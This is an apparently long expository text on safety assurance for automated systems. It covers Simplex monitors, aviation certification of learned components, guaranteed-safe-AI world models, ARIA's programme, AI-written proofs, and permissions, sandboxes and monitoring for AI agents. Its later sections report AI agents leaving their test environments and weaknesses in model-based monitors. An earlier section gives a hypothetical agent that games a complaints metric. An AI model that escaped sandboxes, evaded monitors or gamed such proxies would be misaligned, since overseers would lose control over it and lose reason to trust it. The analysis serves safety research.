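The guarantee does require three other things. One is a plant model accurate enough to show which states are recoverable. If the true equation is x′ = 1.2x + u, the simple controller can recover only from errors below 1.67. An error of 1.6 can now grow to 2.02 before the next check, so the monitor has to switch at 1.28 instead. A designer unsure of the plant has to choose the more cautious boundary, which leaves the learned controller a smaller range of states to operate in.

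The monitor also has to measure how close the plant is to the boundary. If its sensor can be wrong by 0.1, it has to switch 0.1 earlier. A sensor that fails completely is worse, because the monitor may classify the plant as safe when it is in danger, or take control when nothing is wrong, much as MCAS did.

Finally, the system needs a fallback that works from every state inside the boundary. For a boiler, this can be as simple as turning off the burner. A drone can hover or land if it has enough battery. An unstable fighter needs a second controller that can fly it, with working actuators and enough control authority to recover. The fallback also has to be independent of the learned controller, as the Therac-20's protective circuits were independent of its software. If both controllers run on one computer, a crash can disable both.

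## Certifying machine-learned components

An airliner cannot fly with a learned component until a regulator approves the aircraft with that component installed. Under DO-178C, much of the evidence for approval links requirements to the code people wrote to meet them. Nobody writes a neural network's weights, so regulators and industry committees are working out what evidence to require instead. Their methods so far cover narrow components whose failure would do limited harm.

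### Where the usual evidence fails

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" that compared existing standards with how developers build learned components.

One concern was traceability. In the stall-protection example, a reviewer could follow a line of code back to the requirement that the nose go down when a sensor reads above 14°. A network doing the same job might have 13,000 weights, and a reviewer looking at a weight of −0.38 can't tell which requirement it serves or whether the network needs it.

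Test coverage also loses most of its value. The code that runs a simple network is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. A single input runs every line and almost always produces both positive and negative sums, so it tests both outcomes of the check for negative sums and satisfies MC/DC. One test would still be enough if every weight were replaced with a random number. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) likewise note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

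The training data also become part of the specification. When a network is required to find the runway from three miles away, the labelled images define what a runway looks like. If they all show dry runways in daylight, the network may miss one covered in snow, even though the developers trained it correctly. This is a new form of requirements error, and it is harder to spot than a wrong sentence in a specification because a reviewer has to think of snow to notice that the snowy images are missing.

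A report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". "Statistical" here refers to the uncertainty about whether a network will do what its developers intended on inputs they never tested. A fixed network of the kind in the previous section still gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.

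### Learning assurance

EASA substitutes what it calls learning assurance for the missing evidence. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements and handles new or slightly altered inputs.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) reports that EASA and Daedalean used a runway detector, a network that finds runways in camera images, to develop guidelines for certifying machine-learned components. A developer first defines the detector's operating domain, the conditions in which it has to work. These might include distance, height, time of day, weather and type of camera.

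EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in the domain, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes to check how well the data cover it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this a significant hurdle when the domain has many dimensions. Splitting each of five conditions into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes, and doing the same with ten conditions gives ten billion. Even full coverage would not help with a condition that nobody listed, such as glare from wet concrete.

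The data have to meet requirements of their own. Developers record where the images came from, check the labels and test the network on images it didn't learn from. The images also have to represent the whole operating domain.

EASA then asks for a numerical bound on how well the network generalises to new inputs. Suppose the detector finds the runway in all of 3,000 new test images. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free hours, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses the runway in fewer than one image in 1,000. But this holds only if the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service. Ten images from the same approach provide little more evidence than one, and images taken in summer don't show how well the detector works in snow.

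After training, the developer freezes the network and moves it to the aircraft's computer, which may run different software from the training computer. The developer therefore has to show that the move hasn't made the network worse.

The last part of learning assurance is monitoring in use. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect falling performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour. Recorded data can also help accident investigators. Monitoring is the part closest to Downer's explanation of airline safety, in which the most important evidence comes from long service.

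### A network for collision avoidance

ACAS X is the intended successor to the system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in tables. The raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a much reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres exceeds 2 gigabytes, while the latest version of one flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but a wrong answer could turn one aircraft towards another.

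*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) goes through the certification steps for two simplified, open-source versions of the system. The horizontal version can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

The operating domain includes intruders up to 56,000 feet away, in any direction and on any heading, with both aircraft flying at 200 feet per second. The data are the table's entries. Each of the 40 networks covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, or 53,792 situations. There is one network for each combination of eight values of the time to closest approach and five possible previous advisories. The requirement is that the networks' output match the table in all 2.15 million situations.

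Training alone doesn't make the networks match the original table in every situation it lists. The best designs match at least 97 per cent of the data. The developers therefore run every listed situation through the networks and store the correct answer wherever a network is wrong. In operation, the software looks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none. At 97 per cent agreement, it would store about 65,000 corrections. Christensen and colleagues call the combination of networks and corrections a Safety Net. It is nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table and gives the same advice in every listed situation.

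Developers normally keep test data out of training, because a network that has memorised the answers may fail on new inputs. Here the network is meant to memorise them, since the data contain every situation in the specification. A worse network needs more corrections, but the result is just as correct. As with the Simplex architecture, the guarantee doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

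The guarantee covers only the listed situations. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, and a real intruder will almost always be between two of them. The software could round each measurement to the nearest listed value, but someone would have to show that rounding is safe. If it gives the network the exact measurement instead, nobody has checked the network's answer. An earlier study described by Christensen and colleagues checked continuous ranges between the listed values, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds. The real system's tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than those of the simplified versions. Any bad advice in a table would reappear in the Safety Net.

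Most learned components are harder to certify than this one because they have no such table. Nobody can list every possible image of a runway with the right answer beside it. The developers of a runway detector have to rely on a sample of images, and they can't store a correction for an error they haven't found.

### Why learned components stop at Level C

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below Levels A and B, and only if the developers used offline supervised learning. A network trained this way learns from labelled examples before it enters service and doesn't change afterwards. They attribute the limit to a lack of experience and of accepted assurance methods. Developers can't avoid it by presenting the network as a minor part of a larger system.

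Rushby's inequality suggests a further reason. Nobody can claim that a detector known to miss one aircraft in 100 is probably perfect in Rushby's sense, so the developer has to establish its failure rate by testing.

A component must run for 300,000 hours without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets the limit for Level C, which takes about four months with 100 copies running continuously. The same test for Level B would take 34 years. EASA's restriction therefore falls roughly where testing stops being practical. Designers can reduce the reliability required of the network by adding an independent check on its output, because the limits apply to the failure condition and not to each contributing part.

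### Aviation rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation.

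In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. Concept papers are guidance, not law, but EASA was already applying the first two to individual projects in 2023 through special conditions.

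A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is drafting a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first version to offline supervised learning, up to Level C. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

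The FAA has no detailed rules for machine learning. Its 2024 roadmap sets out principles, and the agency agrees with each applicant, case by case, on what evidence is needed. It plans to start with low-risk uses and with networks that stay fixed in service, leaving systems that continue to learn for later. Some adaptive controllers drifted into instability after running well for a long time, which supports this caution.

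The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on evaluating the finished network. The agency wants applicants to measure properties such as the network's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. This concern seems justified, because after decades of DO-178 there is still little evidence on how much its process requirements contribute to safety.

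### How EASA treats generative AI

EASA has no rules for generative AI yet. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists large language models as an example of hybrid AI, which it includes among the techniques that need guidance. EASA's conference in September 2026 included a session on research into these models.

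Language models also make tests harder to repeat. They usually choose each word at random from several likely ones. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* points out, the same input may therefore not give the same output twice. Developers can remove this randomness by having the model always choose the most likely word, but they would still have to define an operating domain for a system that accepts any text.

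### IEC 61508 and industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This guidance doesn't address a neural network that performs the safety function itself.

That advice comes from the 2010 edition, which is still in force. Voting on Part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry (2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). On AI, Part 1 mainly clarifies the scope and refers developers to other documents.

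The new edition divides AI software into three classes. Developers can build and review class I under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified sufficient methods for class III. BSI's draft *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* applies to class I directly and to class II together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It also allows a SIL for hardware that runs AI software of any class. A chip that runs a class III network could therefore have a SIL, but this would not be evidence that the network is safe.

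ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes risks and methods for three uses of AI. A network can perform a safety function, a conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, or engineers can use AI to design safety functions. The second use resembles the Simplex architecture and requires the least trust in the network. As a technical report, TR 5469 doesn't set requirements. TS 22440 will set them for the same three uses, but it is unfinished. The comment period for a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

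### Learned components closest to approval

Collins Aerospace has developed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a low-risk trial at Level D and have agreed on what evidence would show that it complies with the regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see this as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning. But agreeing on the evidence comes before approving the equipment, and recommending an efficient altitude has little to do with safety.

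Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, birds and parachutes, and warns the pilot. AIN (2025) reported that the company was seeking Level C certification from both the FAA and EASA. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* had given early 2025 as the expected date, but AOPA reported that certification was still under way that October. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager then said that a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. Neither regulator is publicly known to have certified PilotEye since, and no other learned component is publicly known to have been approved for a safety function in civil aviation.

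Both products only advise a pilot, who can ignore them. If they prove safe in service, their inability to control the aircraft will explain that at least as well as learning assurance does. Their record would still help regulators learn how networks fail in flight, but it would be weak evidence that a network that moves an airliner's elevators is safe.

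## World models and proofs for general-purpose AI

A stability proof for an autopilot uses quantities that engineers can list and measure, such as height, airspeed and pitch. There is no agreed list of such quantities for a language model that works as an agent, reading text and acting through a computer. Anyone trying to prove such an agent safe would first have to specify what the terms of the proof refer to.

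### The terms of a stability proof for an email agent

Suppose a company lets an agent manage its email. The agent reads incoming messages, answers them, forwards some to colleagues and arranges meetings. Each term from control theory has a clear meaning for part of this job:

| Term | Autopilot | Email agent: available | Email agent: missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Height, speed, angles | Mailbox, calendar, the text the model has read so far | What recipients know, believe and intend |
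| Plant | Aircraft | Mail server | The people who read the messages |
| Plant model | Equations of motion | The server's code | Equations for how people react |
| Equilibrium | Level flight at the target height | No unanswered messages | Correspondence that serves the company well |
| Unsafe set | Stalls, contact with the ground | A payroll file attached to a message to an outsider | Messages that mislead or harm someone |

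Engineers can write down the digital part of the state exactly, but it has an enormous number of possible values. If the model can read 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token has 100,000 possible values, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Size alone doesn't rule out a proof, since the quadrotor proofs covered infinitely many states. But those proofs relied on nearby states behaving alike. A drone at 5.01 metres behaves almost exactly like one at 5 metres, whereas removing "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning.

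An inbox with no unanswered messages is a plausible equilibrium, and the number of unanswered messages is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function. Suppose the agent answers a backlog of 40, and each answer brings 0.3 new messages on average. The backlog falls to 12, then to about 4, and the agent clears it after about 57 answers. If each answer brings 1.2 new messages, the backlog grows to 48 after one round and about 100 after five. Stability therefore depends on how many new messages people send per answer, which changes with how the agent words its answers.

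The agent could also empty the inbox by deleting everything. The Lyapunov function would fall to zero, but the company would lose its correspondence because of an error in the requirements.

A barrier function, which keeps a system out of an unsafe set, suits an agent that handles a company's email better than a stability proof does, because the email doesn't need to come to rest. Part of the unsafe set is easy to define, such as messages that have a payroll file attached and an outside address. A small program between the agent and the mail server could block all of these messages, and engineers could prove that it works whatever the agent writes or receives. But the agent could still disclose salaries by typing them into the body of a message.

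Other harms don't correspond to any set of texts. "Yes, go ahead" is harmless if the recipient wants to book a meeting room, but disastrous if they are about to send the company's savings to a fraudster. Whether the message is safe depends on the recipient's situation and beliefs, and nobody knows how to write down that part of the state.

### Control theory for language models

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, try to supply the missing definitions. They describe a conversation as a game whose state consists of the state of the world, the AI system's internal state and the person's internal state. A chatbot's internal state could be the numbers in which a language model encodes the conversation so far.

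Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting the person's critical needs at all times. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safe chatbot would foresee this and ask the child to take a microwave-safe bowl. They propose a safety filter that checks each intended output for such consequences and changes it as little as possible. The filter resembles the monitor in the Simplex architecture.

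This is a mathematical formulation and a research plan, not a proof about an existing chatbot. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that participants in the conversation generally don't have access to the whole state. Their equations include a function for how a person's internal state changes, but nobody knows that function. They suggest using generative AI to simulate people, since it can already imitate conversation and driving. A guarantee would then hold only to the extent that the simulation was accurate.

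Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control: Why Alignment Needs Formal Control Theory*, argues that much AI safety research consists of observations about particular models, and that control theory could make its results more general. Perrier illustrates this with a toy model in which the state is a language model's weights, the control input is the training update to those weights, and the measurement is a score for the language model's behaviour, such as its toxicity.

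The example assumes that the score is a fixed weighted sum of the model's weights, with coefficients the designer knows, plus random noise. Under these assumptions, standard theory gives an optimal controller, which uses a Kalman filter to estimate the weights from the score. The optimality result is well established, but the assumption that a language model behaves this way is not.

In a version with a single weight, w, the score is cw and the target is zero. If the designers assume that c is 1 and subtract half the score from w at each step, they expect w to halve each time. If c is really 5, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and its magnitude grows without limit. A real model has billions of weights, and the effect of each one depends on the others and on the prompt, so there is no fixed c to measure. Doyle's finding that optimal controllers with Kalman filters have no guaranteed margins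 applies here too.

Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too complex for control theory, and replies that robust and stochastic control are designed for uncertain systems. But robust control needs a limit on the uncertainty, such as the condition a < 2 in the earlier proof, and Perrier's example doesn't derive one for a language model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most ambitious plan for proofs about general-purpose AI. One of them is Steve Omohundro, who had argued that even a chess program could be dangerous. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three parts:

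- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It does the job of a plant model.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, and so defines the unsafe set.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

In the email example, the agent would draft a message and submit it to the verifier. The world model would describe the possible consequences of sending it. If the verifier could show that the probability of a forbidden outcome was below a set limit, the message would go out. Otherwise, the system would block it.

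The proof can be about the drafted message instead of the network that wrote it, which matters because large networks are hard to analyse. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the task to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. A model of the world might likewise be simpler than an agent that acts skilfully in it.

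"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and considers only the top three levels strong enough. At Level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible cases it has not yet covered. Level 9 requires a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is far lower on the scale. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

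Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Critics focus on this requirement and on the specification itself.

### Whether the world model can be accurate enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software was free of certain kinds of internal fault. The proof did not cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a defective transistor. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk in place.

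Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting how a new virus would affect it could mean simulating years of its life. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

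For chatbots, the modeller doesn't even know which people to include, because someone who receives an answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger.

In a comment on the essay, Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience and that engineers have formal models based on those laws. This doesn't answer the objection about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that a perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics don't contain.

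Their better reply is that a world model can be conservative instead of precise. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so they suggest specifying a set of actions each person might take and requiring the proof to hold for every action in the set. Control engineers do the same when they prove stability for a range of plants.

How well this works depends on the size of the set. Suppose the specification forbids confidential sales figures from becoming public, and the world model allows recipients to do anything with a message. The verifier can then approve only messages without confidential figures. The guarantee is strong, but the agent can't send the figures to the company's auditor. If the designers assume that auditors keep secrets, the agent can send the figures, but the guarantee then depends on the auditor keeping them secret.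 Bajcsy and Fisac report the same problem in robotics, where pessimistic models of people make machines too cautious even in ordinary encounters.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system will meet its specification. If the email agent sends 200 messages a day, or 50,000 a year, and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 98 per cent for a day but only 0.7 per cent for a year. The agent may do much better, because many model errors would be harmless. But a guarantee of 99 per cent for the year requires ε to be about one in five million, and nobody knows how to show that a model of people is that reliable.

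Guarantees that cover a shorter period are easier to give, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising a system for a limited time and then checking it again. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a backup if any appear. As a simple backup, an email agent can stop sending messages, although it can't recall the ones people have already read.

They also argue more generally that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, which they could do only if the world were predictable enough to model. The argument has some force, but planning and verifying require different kinds of prediction. An agent that wants a password has to predict one gullible employee, and can try another if the first refuses, while a verifier has to be right about every message it approves. The agent's knowledge of people may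 also be spread across its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are an advantage because regulators can read and challenge them, but they can still be false.

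### Specifying harm, and the case for narrow tasks

Even a perfect world model would only predict what happens, so the specification must also define which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, and find no easy way to formalise it. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

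Designers could use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, but one that tracks harm in normal conditions can stop doing so once a system optimises for it. For example, an email agent could reduce complaints by making the complaints address hard to find. Dickson adds that a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context, so a test for accuracy would not catch all misinformation.

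Proponents reply that many useful guarantees need no general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A commenter on Dickson's essay complains that it attacks the claim that someone could prove any DNA sequence harmless, which is much broader than the real proposals.

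The complaint is only partly fair, because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains both kinds of proposal. A synthesiser that rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens only has to compare strings of letters, and engineers could prove that it does this correctly. But the paper also describes an AI system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit, which requires the biology Dickson says is missing. Another of its examples is a system that stabilises the climate without damaging ecosystems.

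Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but argues that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. Omohundro's main aim is to protect infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, against attacks by AI. Another commenter replies that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that attackers can't make it misbehave. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet is harder, the commenter argues, because the proof would have to include every system the program might affect.

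A narrow guarantee also holds only if the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the DNA synthesiser has no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A user has no way to check this kind of match for a chatbot on a distant server. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies might not accept.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

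Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's outputs against a world model and a specification.

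In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and gave £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects instead. Existing projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end.

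Nora Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became a technical adviser, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme, which will end in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that can withstand AI-assisted attacks. ARIA also says that events have disproved its hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

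These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of restricting it, so the change is not evidence that world models can't work. But the best-funded effort to develop this approach now focuses on verifying AI outputs, such as code, rather than how a general-purpose agent behaves. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy grids, transport and medical devices.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so people will keep using learned systems. Verified software could still limit the damage those systems do, which is closer to the programme's new aim.

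### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The shift to software came as proofs about software were becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years; verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

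Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. A fuzz test feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and reports any crash. The researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications (OpenNET, 2026). A test can show only that a program did not crash on the inputs it tried, while the corresponding theorem covers every input up to 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

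Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the proof checker Rocq. It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee 239 test programs would finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux.

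A similar case in mathematics is Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), in which Claude took 11 days and 13 million lines to produce a proof that a computer could check. The theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, fits on one line.

Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream. By November 2026, Keles, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, found it hard to deny that this had happened, but warned that verified systems can still have bugs.

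### Why cheap proofs do not supply a specification

A proof checker doesn't test whether the statement it checks is what people want. If a language model writes a faulty specification and then proves that a program meets it, the checker accepts the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) therefore argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, models and assumptions.

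The 123 libraries avoided this bottleneck because almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash, and the fuzz tests already expressed that requirement in code. In another case, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matched a published standard. The proof required a task-specific specification, but engineers had written it decades earlier.

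Many programs have no such document. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. A proof that an online shop never crashes would still hold if the shop accepted the same voucher twice. To rule out that fault, someone has to realise that vouchers should work only once and write this down. The email agent's duties contain a great many rules of this kind, some of which depend on what a customer already knows or how a colleague will take a remark.

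Making proofs easier to find doesn't provide a model of society either. The library proofs could use a precise model of the processor because people designed it to follow published instructions. There is no such design to work from when predicting how the recipients of an email will react.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. For example, it could show a manager a draft that one rule would allow and another would block, so that the manager can decide which rule is right. Ammann plans tools of this kind, because people will have to examine specifications and assumptions more carefully as machines take over the proofs. Such tools can expose a missing rule, but someone still has to judge each case, and the gap will go unnoticed if no example reveals it.

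Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world. The results of 2026 fit his forecast about proofs. They provide little evidence about how soon AI will help with world models, since the work on the libraries and Fermat's theorem needed no model of people or biology.

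## Authority limits and certification for general-purpose AI

A relief valve protects a boiler even if nobody has proved anything about the boiler's controller. Similarly, AI developers don't need a world model to limit what an agent can do or to let outsiders examine the evidence for its safety, and they already do some of both. But a limit on an agent is harder to convert into a limit on harm than a limit on boiler pressure is, and neither EU law nor the main American agreement requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

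### Permissions, sandboxes, spending caps and human approval

Developers limit agents in four main ways. For the email agent in the previous section, permissions determine which accounts, files and programs it can use. A sandbox confines it to an isolated environment. A spending cap limits the money or computing time it can use, and human approval requires a person to confirm certain actions before the agent takes them.

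| Limit on the agent | Nearest equivalent on a machine | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Interlock | Misuse of a program the agent is allowed to use |
| Sandbox | Containment building | Faulty work that people take out and rely on |
| Spending cap | Small actuator | Harm that costs nothing to cause |
| Human approval | Human override | Actions the reviewer misunderstands |

An engineer can use a boiler's output to calculate the warmest a house could get. A spending cap of £500 a day on an AI agent doesn't allow a similar calculation of the most damage the agent could do. The agent could stay under the cap and still lose the company £2 million by sending an email that accepts a bad contract, because the damage depends on what the recipient does next.

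Small permitted actions can also add up, as they did with MCAS. An agent capped at £100 per purchase can still spend £5,000 in 50 purchases. A daily limit of £500 prevents this for one agent, but a company running 200 copies could still lose £100,000 a day unless it also caps their combined spending.

Human approval is the most flexible limit, but it takes time. If the agent drafts 200 messages a day and a manager spends two minutes on each, checking them takes almost seven hours. At 20 seconds each, it takes just over an hour, but a manager who has approved thousands of harmless drafts may stop reading them properly. The Therac-25 operator had similarly become used to pressing the key to proceed.

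People therefore have an incentive to give agents more authority, because it makes them more useful. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, finds that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Anyone who had to approve every step of such a task would lose much of the benefit. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that potential harm rises with an agent's access and with the stakes of its work. A more powerful boiler is also more useful and potentially more harmful, but it has to be bought and installed, while an administrator can widen an agent's permissions in seconds.

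### Limits that are not where developers think they are

An engineer can measure a boiler's output directly, but a sandbox is isolated only if every relevant setting is right, and developers can be wrong about that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests that were supposed to run without internet access but had it because of a configuration error.

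AI agents left their test environments in 2026, Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an account of an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. This fits the earlier prediction that a system with a wide range of actions might get around its limits even if each action is weak.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded to an incident in its own testing. The institute paused its riskiest security tests until it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Therac-20's protective circuits met this requirement because they could keep the beam off regardless of what the software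 did.

An AI agent is harder to monitor than a boiler. The monitor in a Simplex architecture compares a few measurements with a known set of recoverable states. No such set exists for an agent, so developers typically have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If the two models are similar, they may share blind spots, just as two computers running the same program share its bugs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

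### Safety cases for frontier models

General-purpose models have no equivalent of DO-178C, so researchers have turned to safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument fails once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and the developer has to rely on the others.

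Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the form of a safety case, with numbered claims and evidence for each. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. That part covers the Mythos 5 model and a slightly more capable one that Anthropic used only internally.

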